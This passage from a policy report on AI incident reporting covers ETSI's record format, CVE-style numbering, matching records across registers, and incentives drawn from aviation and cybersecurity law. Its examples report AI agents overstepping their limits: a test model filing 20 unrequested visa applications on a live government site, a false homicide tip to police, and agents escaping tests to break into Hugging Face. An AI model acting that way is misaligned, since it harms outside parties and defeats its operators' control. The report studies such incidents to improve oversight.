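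Having many taxonomies still has drawbacks. Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the taxonomies in the AI Incident Database covers every entry. Categories based on technology also go out of date. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme written before transformers, the design behind today's language models, and revising the scheme would make old and new records harder to compare. A reporting form should therefore collect facts and leave most of the labelling to trained coders, who can note which version of a taxonomy they used.

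### The visa case as a record

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and information technology, has turned the OECD criteria into a data format. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026) defines a "common container" with 30 fields, the OECD's 29 plus a version number. The standard also sets up a directory of registers.

The visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on the US State Department's website are a useful test of the format, because the facts are fairly clear but the harm is unclear. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model filed one application in May and 19 in August. The table shows how Anthropic might complete the record, with asterisks marking required fields.

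| Field | Possible entry | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Format version* | 1.0.0 or 1.0.1 | Unclear; the standard gives both |
| Title* | Test model filed visa applications on a live government site | Easy |
| Description* | Practice form failed to load; model submitted the real form 20 times | Easy |
| Relation of AI system to incident* | Direct cause, human error, or both | Guess |
| Submitter* | Anthropic, as developer | Easy |
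| Supporting material* | Link to Anthropic's report | Easy |
| Severity* | Hazard | Guess |
| Type of harm* | "No known harm", as free text | Poor fit |
| Date first occurred | A day in May 2026 | Easy for Anthropic |
| Country | United States | Easy |
| Product and version | The Claude model under test | Easy for Anthropic |
| Developer | Anthropic | Easy |
| Amount of harm | "20 applications, none processed" | Poor fit; the options include death, injury and economic loss |
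| Unintended or wrongful use | Yes, with an explanation | Guess; the model, not a person, departed from the plan |
| Parties affected | Government | Easy |
| Effects on human rights | None known | Easy |
| AI principles affected | Safety, robustness | Guess |
| Industry | Public administration, or software | Guess |
| Business function | Research and development | Guess; the form itself belonged to a public service |
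| Critical infrastructure | Blank | Easy; no significant effect |
| Breadth of deployment | "Internal test", as free text | Poor fit |
| Link to training data | Unknown | Guess |
| Link to model | Model went looking for a real form | Guess |
| Usage rights | Restricted access | Poor fit for an internal test |
| Several AI systems involved | None known | Easy |
| Task | "Completing web forms", as free text | Poor fit; no option for agents using websites |
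| Level of autonomy | High, with no human in the loop | Easy |
| Action taken | Mitigation, prevention | Easy, but uninformative |
| Steps to reproduce | Give the model a broken practice form on a closed network | Guess until Anthropic tries it |
| Additional information | One application in May, 19 in August | Easy |

Anthropic could easily supply the names and places, but an outsider would have more trouble. EconoTimes, for instance, identifies the model only as different from the one that sent the police tip.

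Any choice of cause is a guess because several things had to go wrong. The practice form failed to load, the testers had left the model with access to the live internet, and the model then submitted a real form that nobody had asked it to use. A coder who focuses on the model's behaviour will choose "direct cause", and one who focuses on the test set-up will choose "human error".

**The harm fields cause the most trouble.** Since the State Department processed none of the applications, "hazard" fits only if the filings could plausibly have led to harm. Someone who counts wasted staff time as harm might choose "incident" instead. The form then requires a type of harm and doesn't offer "none" as an option. One reporter might write "no known harm", while another selects "public interest" to describe what could have happened. Anyone totalling the records would count the second as actual harm.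 CSET's distinction between actual and possible harm would prevent this. The template by Sidhu and colleagues has the same gap, so both forms would handle near misses badly.

ETSI's format has no fields for when Anthropic discovered the filings, when it told the State Department or how many times the failure occurred. These details would have to go under "additional information", where software cannot easily compare them.

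The checkboxes also leave the action taken unclear, because "mitigation" could describe either of two differing accounts. EconoTimes writes that Anthropic switched off some live web capabilities. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing the company's report, describes a stop to live internet access for all internal evaluations until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring works.

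### Problems in ETSI's annex

Annex A of the standard gives the same fields in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The annex is "normative", meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard has to follow it. It contains several mistakes:

- The severity list includes "incident" twice and omits "disaster", which is in the OECD's list.
- The main text allows free-text answers in most lists, but the annex does not. Software that applied the annex strictly would reject "no known harm".
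- The main text lets a reporter choose several causes or types of harm, whereas the annex accepts only one.
- The annex limits the submitter field to a list of roles, with no room for a name or an email address.
- Some commas between options are missing and the web addresses are placeholders, so a program could not load the annex as printed.

ETSI can correct all of these in a revision. Until then, two organisations could repair the annex differently and end up with incompatible records.

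The choice of required fields is a more serious problem because it is deliberate. Both the main text and the annex make the date, country, product and developer optional, so a valid record could consist of a title, a description, a link and a few labels.

Without a date, an analyst cannot tell whether the incident happened before or after a fix, or easily tell whether two reports describe the same event. The container does not record when the report arrived either. Without a product name and version, nobody can see that failures at three companies involved the same model, or warn a fourth company that uses it. Without the developer's name, a regulator cannot check whether a company keeps reporting the same kind of failure. The description may include these details, but a person or a program would have to extract them from each report.

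A blank field is also ambiguous, because the reporter may not have known the answer, may not have looked or may have preferred not to say. Requiring these fields and accepting "unknown" as an answer would solve most of the problem. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have given the dates of the intrusion and written "unknown" for the model. The authority would then have known that it still had to identify the developer.

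### Fields for the first notice and the final report

The first notice should contain only information that the recipient needs to act and that the reporter can supply within hours. The eight items below draw on the template by Sidhu and colleagues and on the gaps in the visa record. All would be required, but reporters could answer "unknown" and estimate dates.

| First notice | Reason |
|---|---|
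| Incident number and stage of report | Links later reports to this one |
| Reporter, with a contact who can answer questions | Lets the authority follow up the same day |
| What the system observably did | Early observations last better than early explanations |
| Start date, detection date and whether the activity continues | Shows the urgency and how long detection took |
| System, version, developer and operator | Lets the authority warn others who use the system |
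| Who may be affected, in which countries, and whether anyone has told them | Lets victims protect themselves |
| Harm: confirmed, suspected or none known, with the worst plausible outcome | Makes room for near misses without counting them as harm |
| Steps taken and help needed | Shows whether anyone still has to stop the system |

Sidhu and colleagues would also require suspected causes in the first notice, but it would be better to make these optional. OpenAI's first public explanation of the Hugging Face attack did not match what outside investigators found five weeks later, and a company may be reluctant to retract a cause it has given to a regulator. A reporter who already suspects a flaw that others share can mention it in the description.

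The final report can ask for much more, because the company has had weeks to investigate.

| Final report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Date of each occurrence and each notification, and when the activity and the harm ended | Separates slow detection from slow reporting, and avoids an ambiguous "end date" |
| Number of occurrences | Lets one report cover all 20 visa applications |
| The system's tools, permissions and internet access, and any safeguards the operator had switched off | Allows comparison between incidents with similar set-ups |
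| The system's instructions and limits | Shows whether it broke a rule or found a gap in the rules |
| Causes, each marked confirmed or suspected, with the evidence | Lets coders reclassify the incident later |
| Harm to users and to others, with estimates | Counts victims who never used the system |
| Records searched, the period they cover and known gaps | Shows how much the company might have missed |
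| Earlier warnings and similar events | Reveals failures that came back |
| Fixes, and how the company tested them | Shows whether the fix worked |
| Corrections to earlier reports | Stops outdated explanations from circulating |

The row on searched records comes from the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that the company had not said which period, models and types of test its review of past runs covered, or whether it could confirm there were no other incidents. The office also asked for the task prompts and any earlier warnings. The letter's author is a critic of the company, and Anthropic may have had security reasons for withholding some details. But the question about coverage was fair, since the company later found a fourth break-in in a batch that the review had missed.

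Some of these answers should stay confidential. Anthropic did not name the government bodies affected by its models' unintended actions, because some had asked it not to, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A form can meet such requests by marking each field as public or restricted. The authority would still receive the names, while the public version could show only "government agency".

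## Linking separate registers so that they can share reports

A regulator in Brussels and another in Sacramento could each hold a full report on the same failure without knowing that the other had one. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), the companion to the container standard, states that today's AI registers have no common way to find each other or exchange records. Cybersecurity had the same problem in the 1990s, but it now has shared identification numbers for software flaws, common formats for describing attacks, and labels that specify how widely a recipient may share information.

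### Numbers for software flaws

Until 1999, each maker of security software had its own names for flaws, so a customer with two scanners could not easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. That year MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known flaw a number. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, is CVE-2014-0160.

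MITRE leaves most of the numbering to other organisations. By 2025 more than 450 could assign CVE numbers, many of them software companies covering their own products. When someone reports a flaw, the responsible organisation assigns it a number and publishes a short record naming the product and the versions at risk. Under CVE's counting rule, flaws that a developer could fix independently get separate numbers. AI incident reporting has no equivalent rule, as Anthropic's visa applications showed.

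A CVE number identifies a flaw, so it could cover the flaw in JFrog's software but not the break-in at Hugging Face. Software companies also have a conflict of interest when they decide whether their own products have flaws. Duplicates still occur, too. Two teams found Heartbleed independently, and it received two numbers. The CVE programme rejected the second, CVE-2014-0346, but kept its page with a pointer to the first, so anyone who had used the wrong number could still find the right record.

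### One steward or many

In a leaked letter on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned CVE's board that the government contract for running the programme would expire the next day. CISA, which pays for CVE, then extended the contract by 11 months. Had it lapsed, companies that already held blocks of CVE numbers could have kept assigning them for a while, but nobody else was ready to run the central list. CVE has hundreds of participants, but it came within a day of stalling because it depended on one agency's budget.

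Several board members responded by announcing a foundation to take over CVE, and the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, launched a decentralised alternative called Global CVE (GCVE). Each organisation that issues GCVE numbers has its own issuer number, which forms part of every identifier it creates. Issuer 0 stands for the original CVE programme, so Heartbleed becomes GCVE-0-2014-0160. Issuers therefore cannot create the same identifier by accident, and they do not have to ask a central office for blocks of numbers.

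However, two issuers can number the same flaw separately, perhaps under different counting rules, and someone then has to link the records. GCVE also has one central element, the directory of issuers, which CIRCL maintains. The directory is a short file that anyone can copy, so existing issuers could carry on if CIRCL closed.

Having many organisations issue identifying numbers for AI incidents would work better than having one, since no world body exists to do it and national authorities will keep their own files anyway. Duplicates would probably be a bigger problem than they are for software flaws, because engineers can inspect the code to see whether two reports describe the same flaw, and incidents have no fixed equivalent to check.

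### Formats and handling labels

*STIX* (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a machine-readable format for describing cyberattacks. It breaks a description into objects, such as a victim, a piece of malware or a technique, and records the relationships between them. Each object has an identifier and the date of its last change, so a recipient can replace an old version with a new one.

*TAXII* is the system for delivering STIX objects. A server holds collections of them, and a subscriber's software periodically downloads everything added since it last checked. With a similar system, AI authorities could have received the corrected account of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone having to remember who had the old one.

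STIX describes attackers better than accidents. The specification for version 2.1 calls its incident object a "stub" that contains little beyond a name and a description. Two companies reporting the same intrusion would also give it different identifiers.

A good format also does not ensure that organisations share data. The US government runs a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, that distributes threat data in STIX. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the volume of data shared through it had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

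Senders use the *Traffic Light Protocol* to show how confidential a report is. They attach one of five labels defined by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in AI reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The individual recipients only | Passwords that an agent still holds |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The name of a victim that asked for privacy |
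| Amber | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | An unfixed flaw that a cloud company's customers must work around |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community | How agents got out of a sandbox |
| Clear | Anyone | A public summary |

The labels are easy to learn, and a sender can give different parts of a report different labels. But they are a convention, with no penalty for breaking it. They only restrict who may see information, so an amber label would not stop a regulator from using the report to open a case. FIRST says the labels have no effect on freedom of information laws. A public register therefore needs a legal exemption, like those in California and New York, before it can promise to keep a red item secret.

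### ETSI's directory of registers

ETSI's framework modestly sets out to help people find registers. Its basic unit is a *resource record*, which describes a register or another source of information and not an incident. Suppose a university in Nairobi opens a register of AI incidents in East Africa. Its record might look like this:

| Field | Required? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Yes | 1.0.1 |
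| Resource type | Yes | repository |
| Name | Yes | East African AI Incident Register |
| Address | Yes | The web address of the register's search page |
| Contact | Yes | The editor's name, postal address and email |
| Access | No | Summaries open to all; full reports for members |
| Additional information | No | In English and Swahili; uses ETSI's common container |

Leaving the access field blank means that the resource is public. Besides "repository", the type can be "spec" for a technical specification, "enrichment" for supporting material such as an inventory of an AI system's components, or "list" for another directory in the same format. The last type lets separate directories form a network:

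1. The university publishes its record in a list on its own server.
2. It asks the keeper of a larger list, say a Kenyan government agency, to add a record pointing to the university's list.
3. A third list, kept in Europe, already points to the Kenyan one.
4. A program that starts with the European list follows the pointers to Kenya, then to the university, and finds the register.

The university needs nobody's approval, and a closed group can keep a private directory in the same way. If one server fails, copies of its list can survive elsewhere. But the record has no date field, so a program cannot distinguish a current copy from an old one. ETSI says that servers can replicate and synchronise their lists, but it doesn't specify how. It also gives no procedure for new registers to ask to be listed.

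The published version is also unfinished. In the sample records, ETSI's own directory has the type "repository" instead of "list", so a program looking for further lists would skip it. The directory's address is still marked "TBD". The machine-readable annex, like the container's, has punctuation errors that would stop a program from loading it.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) argues that a standard needs agreed test procedures, tools and certification to work in practice. Even a basic conformity test would have caught these mistakes.

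**The framework leaves the harder parts of sharing to others.** Nobody checks whether a listed register is genuine or whether its reports are true. The framework doesn't merge duplicates or require anyone to share anything. ETSI's list of terms includes an identifier that "uniquely identifies an AI Incident", but neither the resource record nor ETSI's common container has a field for it.

ETSI modelled the framework on GCVE, which it describes as both "newly emerged" and "well-established", though GCVE was less than a year old at the time. ETSI copied GCVE's idea of a shared directory but left out its numbering, which would have done more to solve the problem of duplicates.

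### One event in three registers

EU law is likely to produce duplicate reports even if every company follows it. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider reports a serious incident to the authorities of each member state where it occurred, and each authority must notify the Commission. Article 26 also requires a business using a high-risk system to tell both the provider and the authorities about a serious incident it identifies. The Commission could therefore receive three or more reports of a single failure that occurred in three countries.

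The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it can be to match such records. The three records below are invented, but they are based on the real dates and on what each party knew.

| | Register A | Register B | Register C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Hugging Face | OpenAI | A volunteer using news reports |
| Title | Intrusion by unidentified AI agent | Agents left test environment | OpenAI models hack Hugging Face |
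| Date | 11 July, when the intrusion began | 8 July, when the test round began | 21 July, when OpenAI announced it |
| Developer | Unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Victim | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Harm | Critical infrastructure | Economic/property | Financial loss |

Registers A and B use ETSI's eight harm labels. Register C uses the 13 labels in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which a language model applies to every entry in the AI Incident Database. MIT has separate labels for financial loss and property damage, while ETSI has one label for both. A program can therefore translate either MIT label into ETSI's, but it can't determine from ETSI's label which MIT label applies.

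A shared incident number would be the simplest link. Register A could issue one on 16 July, Hugging Face could give it to OpenAI when the companies compared evidence on 20 July, and OpenAI could quote it in its own report. Without a number, registers have to rely on rules for matching reports.

| Rule for joining records | Result here | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same incident number | Joins all three if everyone quotes it | Misses reports filed before anyone sees the connection; a mistyped number joins unrelated events |
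| Same developer, dates within a week | Misses A, and joins B to OpenAI's server outage of 4 July | Confuses separate failures at one company |
| Same victim, dates within a week | Joins A and B but misses C | Confuses two attacks on the same victim |
| Similar descriptions | Probably joins B and C | Could add the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which sound much alike |
| Same technical evidence, such as a stolen password | Joins A and B | Misses C, because outsiders lack the evidence |

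The last rule is close to how the two companies actually made the connection. Registers could apply it without revealing the evidence by comparing *hashes*, which are scrambled fingerprints of data. This is reasonably safe for a long random password but less safe for a company's name, because someone could hash every likely name and look for a match.

A CVE number would be a poor substitute for an incident number because every attack that used the same flaw would share it. Shared numbers help in tracing a common cause but not in counting events.

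A program can also weigh several clues together. The usual method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, asks how much more often a field agrees in two reports of the same event than in reports of different events. Suppose that three registers hold 1,000 records each. That makes three million possible pairs between registers. If 300 of them are true matches, the odds that a random pair matches are about 1 to 10,000. Each clue then multiplies those odds. The multipliers here are made up for illustration:

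| Field | If it agrees | If it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 8,000 | 0.2 |
| Date, within a week | 20 | 0.41 |
| Developer | 9 | 0.11 |
| Harm label | 2.5 | 0.63 |

For A and B, the victim and date agree, the harm label differs, and the unknown developer has no effect. Multiplying 1/10,000 × 8,000 × 20 × 0.63 gives odds of about 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of a match. The chance for B and C is 88% if the program is set up to count "financial loss" as "economic/property" harm, and 65% if it isn't. The chance for A and C is 17%.

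A program that joined every pair scoring above 80% would link A to B and B to C, and so group all three, even though A and C look like different events when compared directly. This chaining helps here, but one false link elsewhere could merge two large groups of unrelated reports. C is hard to match mainly because of its date. If the volunteer had entered 11 July, A and C would also have scored 91%. In this example, agreeing to record the date an event happened, rather than the date the news came out, would improve matching more than agreeing on harm labels.

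Real registers would have to estimate the multipliers from records already matched by hand. The method also assumes that the clues are independent, which is doubtful, since a reporter who doesn't know the developer may be unsure of the date too. Small error rates matter because there are so many pairs. A rule that wrongly joined one pair in 10,000 would produce about 300 false matches, as many as there are true ones.

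Failing to match two records of the same event counts it twice, and wrongly matching records of different events can hide one of them. Registers should therefore link records without merging them, and note who made each link and why. The AI Incident Database already keeps reports and incidents separate. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, for example, lists report 7977, a news item about a police officer who misused a licence-plate reader system, under incident 1697. If an editor later decides that a report belongs to a different incident, they can change the link without changing the report.

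### Who has adopted any of this

CVE, STIX and the Traffic Light Protocol are widely used in cybersecurity, but AI registers have barely begun to connect. No register is publicly known to use ETSI's resource record. In August 2025, ETSI told a study group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, that it had started work on the standard (ITU, *LS/i on new work item in ETSI TC SAI*, 2025). This notice was a courtesy between standards bodies and did not commit the ITU to any action.

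NIST describes a working draft of ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard that turns the OECD framework into a "minimally sufficient" set of data for an incident report. It would be a rival to ETSI's container, which is based on the same framework. If the two standards differ on details such as required fields, registers that nominally follow the OECD framework may still need a translation table to share reports.

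The most ambitious industry plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for it on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* says SAFE would confidentially collect incidents and near misses, promptly inform those affected, and turn recurring failures into shared controls. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped to write the draft, according to Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the host's announcement.

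Members would report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an incident would still be reportable if the model mistook its environment for a simulation.

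SAFE also has staged deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure. A confidential report to the exchange would follow within four business days, a public preliminary report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on fixes within 90 days. Unlike most AI reporting laws, the plan puts notifying victims before reporting to a central body.

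SAFE's main weakness is its limited reach. Membership is voluntary, and when the draft came out, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, whose models had caused the best-known break-ins, belonged to the alliance. Governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official and a pilot, objects that the draft gives no role to any international public institution. He contrasts this with NASA's role as a neutral party in aviation reporting, and warns that the pilot phase will fix the categories before most countries have a say in them.

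Accascina wants bodies such as the OECD to offer help in aligning data formats, in return for access to SAFE's pooled lessons. This would be worth doing early, because the Linux Foundation's announcement mentions neither the OECD framework nor ETSI's standard, and SAFE could easily end up with its own format. An issuer number and a field for other registers' incident numbers would be easy to add to a draft. They would let others see that two records concerned the same event, while SAFE kept its reports confidential.

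## Getting companies and individuals to report candidly

Shared formats and incident numbers only help with reports that somebody files, and a company that discovers an embarrassing failure may do better by keeping quiet. Suppose an AI developer finds that one of its agents entered another firm's server and did no visible damage. Telling the victim and the regulator would cost the developer 10 made-up units in legal fees, lost customers and bad press. If it says nothing and the truth comes out, a fine and accusations of a cover-up raise the cost to 40. If the truth never comes out, silence costs nothing. If the chance of discovery is *p*, silence costs 40*p* on average, which is less than the cost of reporting whenever *p* is below 25%.

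| Policy | Cost of disclosing | Cost if caught | Silence pays while the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Heavier fine for concealment | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Safe harbour for companies that report | 4 | 40 | 10% |
| Both | 4 | 80 | 5% |
| Cap on damages for everyone | 5 | 20 | 25% |

The last row shows how a safe harbour can fail. A law that halves a company's losses whether or not the company reports does not change its decision. The protection has to be worth more to companies that report than to those that stay silent.

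Better detection raises the chance of discovery without changing these thresholds. At the starting point, a developer has a 10% chance of being discovered. It would lose an average of 4 by staying silent and 10 by disclosing, so it stays silent. If monitoring by victims and outsiders raises the chance to 30%, the average loss from silence rises to 12, and the developer does better by disclosing.

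Some AI incidents probably have a low chance of being discovered, as the unnoticed break-ins by Anthropic's models and the false tip to Philadelphia police suggest. If that chance is 5%, being caught would have to hurt a company more than 20 times as much as disclosing the incident before disclosure made sense. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is unlikely to create that large a gap for a frontier developer.

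Yet Anthropic disclosed both episodes. Companies also care about their standing with governments, staff and investors. The arithmetic leaves this out, so it is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting what a particular company will do.

### How aviation made reporting worthwhile

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died, according to NASA (2021). Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn other airlines.

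The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for the system and grants the immunity, and NASA has run it since April 1976. The analysts are pilots, retired air traffic controllers and retired mechanics. NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's rules describe what happens to a report:

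1. NASA stamps it with the date and time. The top of the form, the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If they see a hazard, they can send an alert without names to whoever is able to fix it.
3. Analysts group reports about the same event and select some for full analysis. They may phone the reporter to clear up details.
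4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report, and put the coded account in a public database.
6. NASA destroys the original.

Most reports stop before the fifth step. Fewer than 20% enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.

The reporter gets two protections, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. First, the FAA will not ask NASA for a report or use its contents in an enforcement action. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

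- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is that proof, so a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude gains by reporting, because the strip offers protection if the mistake is discovered. In the terms of the table above, disclosing an honest mistake has almost no downside, so staying silent is rarely the better choice even when discovery is unlikely.

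Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA forwards those reports with the names attached. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the accident investigators and the FAA. A report to NASA also does not replace any report that another rule requires. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. The 2023 total was 106,087, and NASA says it now usually gets more than 10,000 a month, although it got 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots submitted 53% of that month's reports, and mechanics only 3%. Since 1976 the system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts lead to small repairs. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X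 on a closed stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway.

NASA cannot order such repairs, and it calls the number of crashes the system has prevented "unknowable". The number of reports does not measure danger, since it depends on who chooses to write in. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with any statistical claim based only on that number.

AI regulators could not copy the arrangement unchanged. The FAA's promise is valuable because the FAA controls the punishment that pilots fear, the loss of a licence. An AI developer has to worry about lawsuits, lost customers and regulators in several countries, and no single agency can protect it from all of these.

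It would also be harder to keep AI incident reports anonymous than aviation reports. With 10,000 aviation reports a month, almost any crew could have been the one that misread an approach to an airport. But only a few companies train frontier models, so readers could tell that a report about 700 agents attacking a model-hosting site involved OpenAI, even with every name removed.

### Legal protection for cybersecurity reports

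US cybersecurity law relies more on limiting what others can do with a report than on hiding who submitted it. Two statutes set these limits in different ways.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies voluntarily share defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government. These indicators are technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious web address. According to the Act's text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that followed the Act's rules, and state and local governments cannot use the indicators they receive to regulate a company's lawful activity. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists the other main protections, which are that sharing does not count as an antitrust violation and that the information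 is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal details.

As of early December 2026, a stopgap keeps the Act's protections in force until 11 December, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Act expired on 30 September 2025, Congress revived it on 12 November, and it lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026. A further extension ran to the end of September. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the short renewals make it difficult for companies to know whether they can rely on the Act.

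The lapses offer a rough test of how much the protection matters. The Congressional Research Service expected that companies might share less without it. But Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's sharing centre, said the 2025 lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members, according to *CISA gets temporary extension through January*, a blog post by the vendor Paubox. His remark is more credible because it weakens his own case for making the Act permanent or extending it for at least ten years, which he also made in an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*. However, it covers only one sector over six weeks, and members may have expected Congress to restore the law.

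CIRCIA, the law on mandatory cyber reports, exempts those reports from freedom of information laws, preserves legal privilege and trade secret protection, and bars lawsuits over the act of reporting, according to its text on govinfo. A summary by PolicyRisk adds that, with narrow exceptions, nobody can use the report, or documents that exist only to prepare it, as evidence in court. CISA must remove the company's identity before sharing the information with the public or with operators of critical infrastructure.

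None of this protects the company from claims about the attack. A customer whose data was stolen can still sue and demand the server logs, but cannot quote what the company told CISA. This limit seems sensible because the victim loses only a document that might not have existed without the protection.

AI incidents fit these laws poorly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2015 Act does not specifically address AI. A password that a rogue agent had stolen might qualify as a threat indicator. Other developers would learn more from an explanation of why the agent attacked, including its instructions, the safeguards its operator had switched off and the warnings staff had missed, but that explanation probably would not qualify.

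### Sharing centres and plans for an AI version

An *information sharing and analysis centre*, or ISAC, collects threat information from companies in one industry and shares it with the others. Health-ISAC, where Weiss works, does this for healthcare. Members have a direct reason to contribute because they rely on each other's warnings. They can also let the centre deal with the government for them. The 2015 Act supports this arrangement, and its renewal in November 2025 removed doubts about companies' participation in the centres, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025).

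The White House proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. A year later, it announced a group in which AI developers and essential service providers would share information about software vulnerabilities that AI had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). On 12 November 2026, the federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

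The vulnerability group and the November discussion deal with software flaws and the people who exploit them. Neither gives a developer a protected place to explain what its own model did wrong. The industry's SAFE draft would provide one, but only for companies that choose to join.

An AI centre would also need a clear purpose. Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that people often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and that mechanisms built on this confusion will serve none of them well. The forum's members may prefer sharing among themselves to reporting to a regulator, but the distinction is sound. The Congressional Research Service draws a similar distinction between the 2015 Act, under which information flows continually in all directions, and CIRCIA, under which companies occasionally send a report to the government. A sharing centre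 could warn five rival developers about a sandbox flaw within hours, but a regulator would not learn from it which developer had ignored the flaw for two months.

### Protecting employees and outside researchers

Safe harbours reduce the risk to companies of disclosing incidents. Companies also have more reason to disclose when employees and outside researchers can safely speak up, because each person who can do so raises the chance that a concealed incident will become known.

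SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

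California's AI law protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

The OpenAI affair shows how much this leaves out. An infrastructure engineer who had seen the agents' message board in May and wanted to warn the state would probably not have counted as a covered employee. To qualify, even a safety researcher would have had to connect a few notes on a file server with a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, but it is not obvious that OpenAI had broken a law at that point.

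The EU ties protection to breaches of the law instead of catastrophic risk. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors, to people who report infringements of the Act. An engineer who reports something alarming that looks neither illegal nor catastrophic is not protected under either system. If regulators want employees to report near misses, they have to extend protection to these reports.

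People outside the company face different risks. A developer's terms of service may forbid the very tests that reveal a flaw, so a researcher who finds one can lose their account or receive a legal threat. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, make three proposals:

- researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of good-faith conduct;
- developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, not only security bugs, and promise not to act against researchers who follow the rules;
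- a coordination centre would pass each report to every company that might be affected.

The third proposal matters because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, and a researcher who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed. Flaw reports also create a dated record of what a developer knew, which would be valuable after a later incident. However, a developer can only make promises for itself, so it cannot protect a researcher from prosecution or from legal action by a third company whose systems the test happened to reach.

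### What companies disclosed voluntarily in 2026

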